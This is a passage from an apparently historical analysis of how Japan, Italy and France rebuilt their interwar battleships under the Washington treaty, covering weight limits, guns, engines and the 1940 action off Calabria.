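The second round started with the battleships Fuso and Yamashiro, followed by the Ise and Nagato classes and the Kongos. Osprey describes the aim as bringing the battle fleet up to a uniform standard for a decisive battle against the US Navy. The approximate speeds in the table fit that description. The six slower battleships had ranged from 23 to 26.5 knots and ended up at about 25, so they could manoeuvre together, while the Kongos became a separate fast group.

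| Ships | In the yard | Engine power | Top speed | State of the work on 31 December 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuso, Yamashiro | 1930–35 | 40,000 to 75,000 horsepower | 23 to 24.7 knots | Complete |
| Haruna, Kirishima, Kongo | 1933–37 | 64,000 to 136,000 | 26 to 30.5 | Two complete; Kongo had run sea trials |
| Nagato, Mutsu | 1934–36 | 80,000 to about 82,000 | 26.5 to 25 | Complete |
| Ise, Hyuga | 1934–37 | 45,000 to 80,000 | 23 to 25 | Hyuga complete; Ise nearly so |
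| Hiei | 1936–40 | To 136,000 | 18 to about 30 | Barely begun |

Japan had finished or nearly finished the second rebuilding of three of the Kongos by the time it left the treaty, although some histories place the work later. The Haruna was back at sea in 1934 or 1935, and the Kirishima in 1936. The Kongo was running trials off Tateyama in November 1936 and was only a few weeks from completion.

#### Engines and hulls

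The power a ship needs rises with at least the cube of its speed, because the water's resistance grows with at least the square and the engines must overcome it over more distance each second. Raising a Kongo's speed from 26 knots to 30.5 therefore required at least 60 per cent more power. The ships received more than double their previous power because they were now heavier and because the waves a ship makes absorb a rapidly growing share of its power as it approaches its top speed. To reduce that loss, the yards lengthened the Kongos' sterns by about 25 feet and those of the other three classes by a similar amount.

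The Fuso class shows how much power a bulge could use up. By the cube rule, the old hull would have needed about 50,000 horsepower to reach 24.7 knots, but the rebuilt ships had 75,000. Much of the extra 25,000 must have gone into moving a hull some 14 feet wider. The Nagato and Mutsu received almost no extra power and lost about 1.5 knots. A navy could fairly argue from these cases that bulged ships needed new engines, but that argument does not cover the Kongos, which ended up 3 knots faster than when they were new.

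New boilers made the extra power possible without larger engine rooms. In the Fuso class, six oil-fired boilers replaced twenty-four, much as in the British Warspite. All the rebuilt ships now burned only oil.

#### Guns and fire control

The shipyards increased the main guns' maximum elevation to about 43 degrees in most of the battleships, some for the second time, though reference works disagree about individual turrets. They fitted the Nagato and Mutsu with turrets made for the Tosa class, two battleships that Japan had given up under the treaty. They had altered these turrets in storage to let the 16-inch guns elevate to 43 degrees, which extended the range from about 33,000 yards to more than 41,000.

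Ships needed better ways of finding the target at such ranges. An optical rangefinder sights the target from two points a known distance apart and works out the range from the difference in angle. For a given error in measuring the angle, the error in range grows with the square of the distance, so an instrument that is 100 yards out at 15,000 yards would be 400 yards out at 30,000. A wider instrument reduces this error, and mounting it higher lets its operators see further over the horizon. The Japanese yards built the foremasts up into tall towers, known as "pagoda masts", crowded with rangefinders, directors for aiming the guns and platforms for lookouts. They became the most recognisable feature of the rebuilt fleet.

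The ships also received thicker decks, larger bulges and more anti-aircraft guns. On the Kongos, eight 5-inch guns that could fire at both ships and aircraft replaced the 3-inch anti-aircraft guns. Each rebuilt ship carried three seaplanes to spot where its shells landed.

### Every class exceeded the limit

The table compares each class's treaty figure with its standard displacement before and after rebuilding. The final figures are approximate, and the Kongo's rebuilt sister ships were up to 630 tons heavier than the Kongo.

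| Class | Treaty figure, 1922 | Standard displacement before rebuilding | Standard displacement after rebuilding | Growth from treaty figure | Growth in standard displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kongo | 27,500 | 26,330 | 31,720 | 4,220 | 5,390 |
| Fuso | 30,600 | 29,330 | 34,700 | 4,100 | 5,370 |
| Ise | 31,260 | 29,990 | 35,800 | 4,540 | 5,810 |
| Nagato | 33,800 | 32,720 | 39,130 | 5,330 | 6,410 |

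The two starting points differ by 1,080 to 1,270 tons, about the gap expected if Japan's treaty figures included part of the fuel. The last column is therefore the fairer comparison. In it, every class is more than 2,300 tons over the limit, and the Nagato class is more than 3,400 tons over.

The increases are smaller when measured from the treaty figures, but every Japanese class still grew by more than the 3,000 tons allowed. A confusion of units cannot explain the excess. If the final figures are in metric tons, as some reference works have them, converting them to long tons lowers each by 500 to 600 tons. The smallest increase over a treaty figure would then still be about 3,550 tons.

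The nine ships that stayed in the battle line grew by a total of 41,000 to 51,000 tons, depending on the starting point. Their combined allowance was 27,000 tons. The Nagato and Mutsu were also about 4,000 tons above the limit for a newly built battleship.

#### Could Japan have defended the extra weight?

The treaty sets the 3,000-ton limit "for each ship". Japan could have argued that it applied to each rebuilding instead, but a navy could then have added 3,000 tons to a ship every few years. Under that reading, both of the Kongo's rebuildings would have been legal, since she gained 3,000 tons in the first and 2,390 in the second. The Nagato would still have exceeded the limit, because she gained more than 6,000 tons in a single rebuilding.

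The clause sets a limit of 3,000 tons on the increase of displacement "thus effected", meaning by bulges and deck armour. On a literal reading, the weight of a longer stern, a taller tower or bigger engines does not count, so Japan could have stayed within the limit if its bulges and deck armour alone added no more than 3,000 tons. This reading works only if the treaty allowed changes that had no defensive purpose. It would also have left outsiders unable to check compliance with the only numerical limit in the clause, because the weights of armour, steel and machinery appear separately only in a ship's design papers.

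### Which changes broke the clause and which used its silences

The excess weight is the clearest breach, but changes to the side armour of the Kongos may have been another. At some point between the wars, the yards thickened the thinner parts of the main belt to make it a uniform 8 inches. If they did this before 1937, Japan broke the explicit ban on "alterations in side armour".

The clause mentions neither new engines nor longer sterns, so their legality depended on whether every reconstruction needed a defensive purpose. If it did, the new engines in the Fuso and Ise classes could be justified in part as compensation for the bulges, but the doubling of power in the Kongos could not. A 30-knot ship was certainly harder for a submarine to hit, but accepting that as a defensive purpose would have allowed any increase in speed.

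Armour on turrets and barbettes is hard to classify because it is neither side armour along the hull nor deck armour. The navy could count turret roof plates as protection against aircraft, since a bomb can hit the roof, but thicker barbettes mainly keep out shells.

The Nagato's replacement turrets came closest to breaking the ban on changing the guns, but did not clearly break it. The ship had eight 16-inch guns in four two-gun turrets both before and after the work. The clause forbade a change in the "general type of mounting", so a better turret of the same type was probably legal. The new turrets also allowed the guns a higher elevation, which American and British practice had made hard to object to by 1934.

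All three navies had therefore taken advantage of the treaty's lack of rules on engines, fuel and gun elevation. Japan went further than the other two, particularly with the Kongos, and was the only one whose rebuilt battleships exceeded the 3,000-ton limit on added displacement by every available measure.

### What other navies knew

The British government had heard of Japan's plans for its guns by 1923, when Commander Bellairs raised them in the Commons. Britain was making representations to Tokyo in July 1924, according to Hansard (1924). Work on the Haruna began that year, and the representations did not prevent the change.

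Japan could not completely hide the later rebuildings. Photographs taken before and after would show the new tower, the missing funnel and the longer stern. The added weight was harder to determine because most of a bulge is under water, but a naval attaché who obtained a few dimensions could have discovered the excess. The Kongo was originally 692 feet long at the waterline, 92 feet wide and 27.6 feet deep in the water. After the second rebuilding, she measured about 720, 102 and 31.9 feet. The product of the three dimensions rose by a third. Part of that increase came from the heavier load she carried when the yard measured the later draught, but no allowance for fuel could bring her growth down to the treaty's limit of 3,000 tons.

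A foreign government that made this calculation could have done little with it. No court could hear the complaint, and an accusation would have invited Japan to ask about American engines, British turrets or the two 36,000-ton American carriers. By the mid-1930s Britain and the United States were trying to keep Japan in the treaty system, so they had reason to avoid a quarrel over a few thousand tons on old ships.

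The fast Kongos threatened American supply lines across the Pacific. This was one reason the US Navy eventually ordered the even faster Iowa class, battleships designed for 33 knots.

### The end of the treaty

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice, so all its limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. When Japan gave notice, the navy had already begun most of the second round of rebuilding. The Fuso, Yamashiro and Haruna were finished or almost finished, and the Nagato, Mutsu, Hyuga and Kirishima were in the yards. Only the Kongo, Ise and Hiei entered the yards afterwards.

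Japan made its decision because it wanted to replace the 5:5:3 ratio with a common upper limit for the three largest navies, not because of rebuilding. It pressed this demand at a conference in London that ran from 9 December 1935 to 26 March 1936 (Office of the Historian, *London Naval Conference, 1935*). According to an American statement to the Senate, reproduced on ibiblio, Japan left within weeks because the other powers would not negotiate on that basis. The United States argued that equal fleets would not give the two countries equal security because their needs differed.

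Christopher Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concluded that the system's breakdown showed the weakness of arms limits that were "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". Rebuilding old battleships is a small example of the technical weakness. But Japan gained more from the loose wording than it lost, so the clause gave it little reason to leave the system.

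#### The one limit on rearming old ships

Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in March 1936 without Japan. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains no equivalent of the rebuilding clause. It sets no allowance for added protection and does not ban changes to side armour or the number of guns. The only rule specifically for rebuilt ships is Article 3, which barred navies from fitting larger guns when modernising a ship whose existing guns already exceeded the new treaty's limit.

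Article 3 soon stopped applying to any of the signatories' battleships. The new treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937, as the New Zealand parliamentary print in the National Library of New Zealand also shows. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose to 16 inches, and no battleship in the signatories' fleets had a larger gun than that. Article 3 still covered a few other ships, such as the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga, whose 8-inch guns exceeded the new limit for carriers. A signatory could now put 16-inch guns in an old battleship that had carried 12-inch ones, which the Washington treaty had allowed only France and Italy to do.

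The United States continued to ask about Japan's guns after the deadline. On 4 June 1937, Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1937) wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* that an American inquiry to all the Washington Treaty powers about gun calibre was "intended primarily for the Japanese Government". President Roosevelt needed the answer to choose the guns for new American battleships. The building holiday was over, and both governments now cared more about new ships than about further work on old ones.

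The 1936 treaty improved reporting by requiring each signatory to tell the others every January about important alterations it had made to completed ships in the previous year. The reports covered standard displacement, length, beam, draught, engine power, speed, fuel and guns, and the recipients had to keep them confidential until the ship's owner published the information. Other governments could have used these figures to measure directly how much a ship had grown during rebuilding. But the requirement came too late for most of the rebuilding described here, and it never applied to Japan.

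#### The Hiei returns to the battle line

Article 10 of the 1936 treaty required existing training ships, the British Iron Duke and the American Wyoming, to remain training ships. Japan had no such obligation once the 1930 treaty lapsed. The Hiei had entered the yard at Kure in late November 1936, about five weeks before the treaty lapsed, which left time for little more than preparation.

The Hiei's reconstruction lasted until January 1940. The yard restored her fourth turret and side armour, and fitted the engines, longer stern and thicker decks that her sisters had received. Her new bridge tower was a trial for the design used on the Yamato class, the much larger battleships that Japan began building in 1937. At about 32,350 tons, she was the heaviest of the four Kongos. Japan again had all ten capital ships it had kept in 1922.

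## Italian and French rebuilding under a special exception

The treaty allowed France and Italy, but not other navies, to fit larger guns and thicker side armour to their old battleships. The added weight still had to stay within the 3,000 tons allowed for bulges. Italy rebuilt four ships between 1933 and 1940, the first two so thoroughly that only about 40 per cent of their original structure survived. France hardly used the exception. It gave its old ships better boilers and longer-ranged guns of the same calibre, and later built new battleships instead.

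### Why Italy started in 1933

The 1922 replacement table, which ibiblio reproduces, allowed Italy to lay down 35,000 tons of new battleships in 1927 and another 35,000 in 1929, so the building holiday did not force it to rebuild existing ones. France had the same right, but neither country used it in the 1920s.

Engvig's *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* describes the rivalry that ended this pause. French strategists had seen Italy as a possible enemy since 1919, partly because France depended on the sea route to its North African colonies. Italy's fast, heavily armed Trento-class cruisers led them to plan a ship that could hunt cruisers. The French strengthened the design after Germany's "pocket battleships", large cruisers with 11-inch guns, became known in 1929. In December 1932 France laid down the resulting battleship, the Dunkerque, which had a displacement of 26,500 tons,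 eight 13-inch guns and a speed of 30 knots.

Italy then had four battleships, all completed between 1914 and 1916. They carried 12-inch guns and could make about 22 knots, so they could neither catch the Dunkerque nor escape from her. The Italian navy was already designing the new Littorio-class battleships but knew that the first would take years to complete, so it decided to modernise the old ships as a stopgap. Work on the Conte di Cavour and the Giulio Cesare began in October 1933.

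The rebuilt Cavour was ready in time to serve as a stopgap, in June 1937, soon after the Dunkerque entered service and almost three years before the first Littorios. But rebuilding was not much faster than building a new ship of similar size. The Cavour spent three years and eight months in the yard, while the Dunkerque took a little over four years from keel laying to commissioning.

Italy also laid down two Littorio-class battleships in 1934, which Engvig sees as another response to the Dunkerque. France responded with the larger Richelieu class. Italy was therefore building new battleships while improving old ones, which the three largest navies could not do during the building holiday.

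The replacement table had scheduled the Cesare for scrapping in 1935, the Cavour and the Duilio in 1936 and the Andrea Doria in 1937. However, under the scrapping rules in the treaty text from HM Stationery Office, a navy had to start scrapping an old ship when the new ship replacing it was complete or, if the new ship was late, within four years of laying the new ship's keel. For ships begun in 1934, the four-year deadline fell in 1938, after the treaty had lapsed.

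### The Conte di Cavour and the Giulio Cesare

Each ship had thirteen 305 mm (12-inch) guns in five turrets. The yards removed the three-gun turret in the middle of the ship and kept the other four, two with three guns and two with two. This freed space and a lot of weight, since each remaining three-gun turret weighed about 730 tons after the rebuilding.

Workshops bored out the ten remaining guns from 305 mm to 320 mm. The new armour-piercing shell weighed 525 kilograms instead of 452. This 16 per cent increase is consistent with a shell about 5 per cent wider, since weight grows with roughly the cube of diameter. But the ship had lost three guns, so a full salvo weighed 5,250 kilograms, about 11 per cent less than before.

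The yards also altered the turrets so that the guns could elevate to 27 degrees instead of 20, which increased their range from about 26,000 yards to 31,300. However, the rebuilt guns scattered their shells widely, partly because of uneven shell quality and partly because of the performance of the bored-out guns themselves.

The machinery changed even more than the guns. Two sets of geared turbines replaced the old direct-drive ones, and the yards removed two of the four propeller shafts. Eight oil-fired boilers replaced the 20 in the Cavour and the 24 in the Cesare. Power rose by about 140 per cent. Under the rule that the power needed rises with the cube of speed, the extra 5 knots required an increase of only about 85 per cent, although the ships were also heavier. A new bow, built over the old one, made them 34 feet longer and helped them reach the higher speed. On trials in December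 1936, before her rebuilding was complete, the Cesare reached 28.2 knots on 93,000 horsepower.

| | Cavour and Cesare, as built | After 1937 | Doria and Duilio, as built | After 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 577 feet | 612 feet | 577 feet | 613 feet |
| Full-load displacement | 25,086 tons | 29,100 tons | 24,338 tons | 28,882 and 29,391 tons |
| Engine power | About 31,000 horsepower | 75,000 | 30,000 | 75,000 |
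| Top speed in service | About 22 knots | 27 | 21 | 26 |
| Range | 4,800 nautical miles at 10 knots | 6,400 at 13 | 4,800 at 10 | 4,000 at 18 |
| Main guns | Thirteen 305 mm | Ten 320 mm | Thirteen 305 mm | Ten 320 mm |
| Gun elevation | 20° | 27° | 20° | 27° or 30° |

*Reference works disagree about the final gun elevation of the Doria and Duilio.*

#### Protection against torpedoes and shells

Most navies added bulges to the outside of the hull, but Italy put its new torpedo protection inside. The Pugliese system, named after the naval engineer Umberto Pugliese, had a large hollow cylinder along each side of the ship, surrounded by fuel oil or water. An explosion outside the hull would send a pressure wave through the liquid and crush the cylinder, absorbing much of the energy before it reached the inner compartments. The system needed a deep space between the outer hull and those compartments.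 The old hulls were only 92 feet wide, and the rebuilding added less than 2 feet, so the space was too shallow for the system to stop the torpedoes of the 1930s reliably.

The original main armoured deck was only about 1 inch thick, and the second was slightly thicker. The yards increased the total thickness to 5.3 inches over the machinery and 6.5 inches over the magazines. These totals overstate the protection because the armour was in layers across three decks. The yards also added 2 inches to the barbettes.

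The exception also allowed Italy to thicken the belt, but Italy apparently left it at its original maximum of 9.8 inches. The added weight made this armour less useful because the ships now floated between 2 and 4 feet deeper when fully loaded, and the belt had originally risen about 4 feet above the waterline. With any significant load, the belt was almost completely under water, leaving the thinner armour above it to protect the exposed side.

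### Which changes the exception covered

Everything Italy did beyond adding armour and enlarging the guns had to meet the same rules as other navies' work.

| Change | Rule that applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guns enlarged from 305 mm to 320 | Exception, up to 406 mm (16 inches) | Legal |
| Thicker decks and barbettes | Exception and the general permission for deck armour | Legal within the weight limit |
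| Pugliese system | General permission for defence against submarines | Probably legal, though it was not a bulge |
| Thirteen guns reduced to ten | Ban on changing the number of guns | Illegal if read literally |
| Higher elevation and electrically powered turrets | Ban on changing the general type of mounting | Probably legal, as the turrets still held two or three guns |
| New engines and longer bow | No specific rule | Illegal if every reconstruction needed a defensive purpose |
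| Total growth in displacement | 3,000-ton limit | Over the limit |

#### Three guns fewer

Removing the middle turret was the clearest departure from the treaty's text. The rebuilding rule forbade changes in the "number" of main guns, and its wording did not limit the ban to increases. The exception did not lift this ban.

Italy's best defence for removing a turret would have been that permission to use guns of up to 16 inches arguably included permission to carry fewer of them. A 16-inch gun of the same proportions as a 12-inch gun weighs about 2.4 times as much, and no ship of this size could have carried thirteen of them with only 3,000 tons of added weight. This argument is weaker for the guns Italy actually fitted. It bored out existing guns by 15 mm to 320 mm, which did not require removing a turret. The navy needed the weight and space for other improvements, including engines that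 the exception did not mention.

The rebuilt ships had fewer guns but were more powerful overall, because the yards used what they saved on the turret to make them faster and better protected. A ban on removing guns prevents this exchange. The gain in power weakens another possible defense of the rebuilding, which is that the ban was meant to stop navies from making old ships more powerful, and that a ship with fewer guns did not violate that purpose.

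#### How much weight the ships gained

After rebuilding, the ships had a standard displacement of about 26,140 tons. The calculated increase depends on which starting figure is used, as it does for the British and Japanese ships.

| Basis of comparison | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty rating, compared with later standard displacement | 22,145 tons | 26,140 tons | 3,995 tons |
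| Original normal displacement, compared with later standard displacement | 23,088 | 26,140 | 3,052 |
| Full load minus full fuel, before and after | 22,786 | About 26,520 | About 3,700 |

*The treaty rating of 22,500 metric tons has been converted to English tons.*

The smallest result is 52 tons over the limit, so the designers may have started from normal displacement and tried to stay within the allowance. But comparing normal displacement before rebuilding with standard displacement afterward understates the growth, as it did for Japan's Kongo. The last comparison uses the same measure before and after, and it puts the ships about 700 tons over the limit.

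Italy's rebuilding appears to have exceeded the allowance even if only the weight of new protection is counted. The new armour reportedly weighed 3,227 tons, excluding the Pugliese system. Italy's overrun was still much smaller than Japan's on its Nagato class, which gained more than twice the allowance in standard displacement.

#### What other governments could see

The Washington treaty did not require Italy to declare any of these changes, and Italy did not sign the London treaty of March 1936, which required annual notices about altered ships. Foreign governments would have needed dimensions and loading figures to calculate the excess weight. The missing turret was much easier to detect, because anyone could count the guns in photographs from before and after.

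No formal protest against the Italian work is known. By 1933 the United States, Britain and Japan had all started or planned major rebuilding, and none of them would have gained much by drawing attention to the rule's exact terms. France had the most reason to complain, because the rebuilt Italian ships were meant to counter the Dunkerque. But in 1935 France also removed a main turret from the battleship Lorraine, replacing it with a catapult and an aircraft hangar. This reduced the ship's main guns from ten to eight, a change the exception did not cover for either country.

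### When does a rebuilt ship become a new one?

The treaty banned new capital ships outside the replacement table but did not define "new". It measured a ship's age from her completion, and no clause reset that age after a rebuilding, so by this test the Cavour was still a ship of 1915. She would count as new if judged by how much of the original ship survived, since the rebuilding removed about 60 per cent of the structure and all the engines, boilers and smaller guns.

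The 3,000-ton limit could not stop navies from creating new ships out of old ones, because it restricted only added weight. A yard that replaced every plate in a hull with another of equal weight would not have increased the ship's displacement. To prevent such rebuilding, the negotiators would have needed to limit how much of a ship a yard could replace or how much it could spend.

Judged by performance, the rebuilt Cavour was not as good as a new ship of the same weight, even though she was mostly new material. The Dunkerque, which weighed almost exactly the same, was 3 knots faster and had larger guns. The French designers could choose a hull length and width to suit the engines and protection, whereas the Italian designers had to fit theirs into a hull from 1910. That hull's narrow beam limited the Pugliese system, and the extra weight pushed its armor belt lower in the water. The treaty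 also let Italy enlarge the caliber of the guns by 101 mm, but Italy enlarged it by only 15 mm.

Whether a rebuilt ship counted as old or new also affected how much else Italy could build. The two rebuilt ships together displaced 52,280 tons. If other governments had treated them as new, that tonnage could have counted against the 70,000 tons Italy was entitled to begin in 1927 and 1929, leaving less than 18,000 tons, about half of one Littorio at the official weight of 35,000 tons. By rebuilding, Italy kept the whole 70,000 tons for the two Littorios.

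This calculation assumes the longer building holiday agreed in London in 1930 applied to Italy. The original table allowed a further 105,000 tons between 1931 and 1933, enough for both Littorios even if the rebuilt ships had counted as new. Engvig notes that France signed the London treaty but never ratified it. If the treaty did not bind Italy either, the distinction between rebuilding old ships and building new ones mattered much less for Italy's tonnage.

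### The Andrea Doria and the Caio Duilio

Italy began rebuilding its other two battleships in 1937, after the Washington treaty had expired. The Duilio was ready by the summer of 1940 and the Doria that October. The changes closely followed those to the Cavour class. The yards removed the middle turret, bored out the other guns to 320 mm, fitted engines of 75,000 horsepower and installed the Pugliese system. They replaced the old bow with a longer one, instead of building over the old bow as they had on the Cavour class. They also fitted a stronger secondary battery of twelve 135 mm guns and ten 90 mm anti-aircraft guns.

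The Doria and Duilio, rebuilt with no rule in force, give some idea of how much the treaty had restrained the earlier work on the Cavour class. Italian designers were free to add any amount of weight, thicken the belt or replace the turrets entirely. At full load the Doria gained about 4,500 tons and the Duilio about 5,100, compared with 4,000 for the Cavour class. Yet they had the same main guns and engine power as the earlier pair and were slightly slower. The old hulls and the wish to reuse a proven design seem to have limited Italy at least as much as the rebuilding rule did. The comparison is imperfect, since by 1937 Italy was also building the Littorios and may not have wanted to spend more on old ships.

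### France's smaller refits

France had seven battleships of the Courbet and Bretagne classes when it signed the treaty. One of them, the battleship France, sank in August 1922 after hitting an uncharted rock in Quiberon Bay. The treaty let a navy immediately replace a ship lost by accident, even during the building holiday, but France did not do so.

Engvig argues that France's poor finances after the war, more than the treaty, kept the navy from building the ships it wanted, and that the dockyards were slow and had limited capacity. The navy preferred to spend its money on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It planned to fight Italy with fast raiding groups, and the old battleships were too slow to join them. Engvig suggests that shore bombardment was perhaps the only useful job left for the battleships.

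A French assessment after the war found many faults in the Courbet class. The ships burned coal and had no central system for aiming the guns. They had weak protection against torpedoes and plunging shells, and almost no defence against aircraft. Their 12-inch guns could elevate to only 12 degrees, which limited their range to about 14,800 yards, far less than that of any American or British battleship.

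The French navy refitted the three surviving ships several times between 1922 and 1938. It fitted new masts with equipment for directing the guns, larger rangefinders, modern anti-aircraft guns, some oil-fired boilers and geared turbines. The refits did not add bulges and apparently left the decks unchanged. France therefore used little of what the rebuilding rule allowed every navy, and mostly made changes that the rule did not mention.

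The yards removed the bow armour because the ships were too heavy at the bow and took on a lot of water there. This change was harder to reconcile with the treaty, which banned "alterations in side armour". The exception let France "increase" its armour, not remove it, so the work was technically illegal if the plates came from the belt. But it made the ships weaker, so no rival had a reason to object.

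The three Bretagne-class ships had larger, 340 mm guns, and France kept that calibre. It began converting their boilers to oil in 1924 and later gave them geared turbines and better anti-aircraft guns. The ships remained 20-knot vessels with thin decks, well short of the standard Italy reached by 1937.

### French gun elevation and Britain's silence

France increased the elevation of its battleship guns too, though it had finished much of the work before the treaty. It raised the Lorraine's guns from 12 degrees to 18 in 1917, and those of the Bretagne and the Provence in 1919. This extended their range from about 15,900 yards to 23,100.

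Refits that began in October 1922 raised the maximum elevation of the Courbet class's guns to 23 degrees. Without air resistance, this would have increased their range by about 77 per cent. Even with drag, the guns could probably reach well beyond 20,000 yards.

*Time* reported that France was increasing the range of its battleships while Americans were arguing about their own guns. Some Americans took the news as proof that the United States could do the same. *Time* said the cases were different because the treaty specially allowed France and Italy to rebuild their ships in ways it denied to the other signatories. The article treats France as not yet bound by the treaty, so it must date from before France ratified it on 17 August 1923.

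The text does not support that distinction. The exception covers armour and calibre, and increasing a gun's elevation changes neither. If greater elevation counted as illegal reconstruction for the United States, it was illegal for France as well. France had a better defence in timing, since the treaty did not take effect until ratification. That would have covered only the earliest work, because the Courbet and the Jean Bart had their first refits mainly after that date.

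Britain nevertheless seems not to have challenged France. Commander Bellairs's question of May 1923 (Hansard 1923) named only America and Japan. The minister's reply of July 1924 about British representations, also in Hansard, named the same two countries but not France, although the Jean Bart was in the yard at the time.

British officials may have read the exception as broadly as *Time* did, or decided that work begun before ratification was not worth a dispute. A simpler explanation is the balance of naval power. France had six ageing battleships with guns of up to 13.4 inches, while Britain was keeping 20 capital ships, many with 15-inch guns. Longer range brought the French ships closer to the British standard without threatening Britain's lead. The same change to thirteen American battleships would have altered the balance between the world's two largest fleets.

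## What rebuilding gained, what it cost and how the ships fared in war

Rebuilt battleships gained most of their extra speed and gun range from changes that the rebuilding clause did not mention. The clause's bulges and deck armour protected the ships better but made them heavier and, without new engines, slower. In 1940 the longer gun range of one rebuilt ship helped to end a battle off Italy. Most of the rebuilt ships lost in the Second World War were sunk by torpedoes, bombs or close-range gunfire.

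### Five ships compared

France rebuilt no battleship on the scale of the other four navies, so the table leaves it out and includes two Japanese ships.

| Ship | Weight gained, tons | Top speed, knots | Gun range, yards | Deck over magazines, inches | Years in dock | Cost as a share of a new battleship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 1,500 | About 20.5, little changed | 21,000 to 34,300 | 3 to 5 | About 2.5 | Under 18% |
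| Warspite | About 1,550 | About 24, little changed | 23,400 to 32,200 | 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 32% to 39% |
| Kongo | 5,390 | 27.5 to 30.5 | 27,000 to nearly 39,000 | About 2 to 5 | 3 to 4, in two periods | – |
| Nagato | 6,410 | 26.5 to 25 | 33,000 to 41,000 | Thickened | About 2 | – |
| Conte di Cavour | About 3,700 | 22 to 27 | 26,000 to 31,300 | About 2 to 6.5, in layers | 3.7 | – |

*The Nevada's weight gain may be too low and the Warspite's is an estimate. The Kongo's starting range is that of her sister ships. The Warspite's time and cost leave out the bulges she received in the 1920s. The table gives cost shares only for the American and British ships.*

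All five ships gained range, from about 20 per cent for the Cavour to 63 per cent for the Nevada, mainly by raising their guns higher, which the clause did not mention. Raising the guns was also cheap. The US Navy estimated in 1923 that it would cost $500,000 a ship, about 7 per cent of what the Nevada's rebuilding eventually cost.

The Kongo and the Cavour became faster because they received far more powerful engines and longer hulls. The clause did not mention these changes either. The Kongo had lost more than 1.5 knots in her first rebuilding, which kept the old turbines.

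Deck armour was the main improvement the clause expressly allowed, and the yards could add so much of it partly because new machinery was lighter. On the Warspite, the new machinery saved more weight than the new armour added. TracesOfWar's *British battleships of the Queen Elizabeth class (1913)* reports that eight new boilers in the Queen Elizabeth weighed half as much as the twenty-four they replaced. A rule against new engines would therefore have limited protection as well as speed, unless the navy accepted a much heavier and slower ship.

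### What the money could have bought

Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons that the Warspite had cost £2,524,148 to build and £2,362,000 to rebuild (Hansard, 1938). Because prices had risen since 1915, the cost of a newer ship is a better comparison. Hansard's *Capital ships repairs and reconstruction* gives the cost of the Nelson, completed in 1927, as £6,034,593. The forum thread *Optimize the RN for WWII* quotes a history by Ian Buxton and Ian Johnston that gives a July 1936 estimate of £7,468,500 for the design that became the King George V class. Rebuilding the Warspite therefore cost between 32 and 39 per cent as much as a new battleship. The Evening Star's *H.M.S. Warspite* (1937) put her refit at nearly £2.7 million, which would raise the upper figure to 45 per cent.

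Rebuilding her also took six months longer than building her had. Cooper told an MP that the Admiralty had decided on new engines and boilers only at about the time she entered the yard, and then had to negotiate the contracts (Hansard (1938)). The delays continued after the yard finished. Cooper had told the House the previous November that her steering gear needed changes and that the new trials had revealed trouble with engine couplings and slight leaks (Hansard (1937)).

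The Barham, a sister ship, had a refit from 1931 to 1934 that cost £1,085,564, less than half as much as the Warspite's. It thickened the deck over her magazines, but she kept her old engines, and her guns could still elevate only to 20 degrees.

The parliamentary list that gives these costs covers large repairs and reconstruction completed from 1929 onwards, and estimates for work under way in 1936. Its entries total about £11.2 million for sixteen ships, less than the cost of two Nelson-class battleships. The total excludes the second rebuildings of the Renown, Valiant and Queen Elizabeth, which had not yet begun. It is still much less than the £50 million that Ramsay MacDonald expected Britain to save by extending the building holiday.

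### Calabria, 9 July 1940

The action off Calabria, in southern Italy, came closest to testing longer gun range. The British fleet had three battleships with the same 15-inch guns, but only the Warspite's had been altered to elevate higher. They met two battleships that Italy had rebuilt, the Cesare and the Cavour.

Mattesini's *La verità su Punta Stilo su un documento ufficiale dell'Ammiragliato britannico* (2016) transcribes the Admiralty's post-war study of the action, which drew on both British and Italian records. The study gives a maximum range of 32,200 yards for the Warspite and 23,400 for the Malaya and the Royal Sovereign. The Warspite hit the Cesare at 26,200 yards, 2,800 yards beyond the reach of the other two ships. The Admiralty's 1923 figure for the unaltered guns was slightly higher, at 24,300 yards, but the Cesare was still well outside that range.

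The Malaya's shooting confirms the difference, as all seven salvoes she fired at the limit of her range fell short. Cunningham (1948), in *Report of an Action with the Italian Fleet off Calabria*, reported that the first few fell about 3,000 yards short. The Royal Sovereign could make only 20 knots and never got into action.

The shell exploded at the base of the Cesare's forward funnel. It killed or wounded 98 men and put four of her eight boilers out of action, which cut her speed to 18 knots. The Italian commander, Admiral Campioni, had relied on superior speed to withdraw if the British gunfire proved too heavy. He no longer had that advantage and turned away behind smoke.

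The Italian ships also benefited from rebuilding. They had previously made about 22 knots, slower than the Warspite and the Malaya, but the Admiralty study gives their rebuilt speed as 26 knots and the British ships' as 23. They also needed their raised guns to open the duel. Military Wiki's *Battle of Calabria* reports that the Cesare opened fire at 26,400 metres, or about 28,900 yards, nearly 3,000 yards beyond her original range.

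One hit is weak evidence for the value of shooting at such distances. The Warspite fired about 41 salvoes at battleships and cruisers that afternoon, and the study records only one certain hit. Admiral Cunningham wrote that the hit might "perhaps be described as a lucky one". He thought it unfortunate that it drove off a fleet he wanted to fight, but he believed it had shaken Italian confidence.

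Such a shot did not require a rebuilt ship. A month earlier, the new German battleship Scharnhorst had hit the British carrier Glorious with her third salvo. NavWeaps' *Which Battleship scored the longest-range hit on an enemy warship?* puts the distance at about 26,465 yards and calls the two hits a tie, given the accuracy of rangefinders at the time.

Britain also found a way to extend the range of 15-inch guns without altering the turrets. According to NavWeaps, from 1941 it supplied most of the unmodernised ships with a larger propellant charge, which gave a range of 28,800 yards at 20 degrees of elevation with the newer shell. That would have been enough to reach the Cesare, but only the Malaya seems ever to have fired these charges at sea, and only in trials.

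### Torpedoes and bombs

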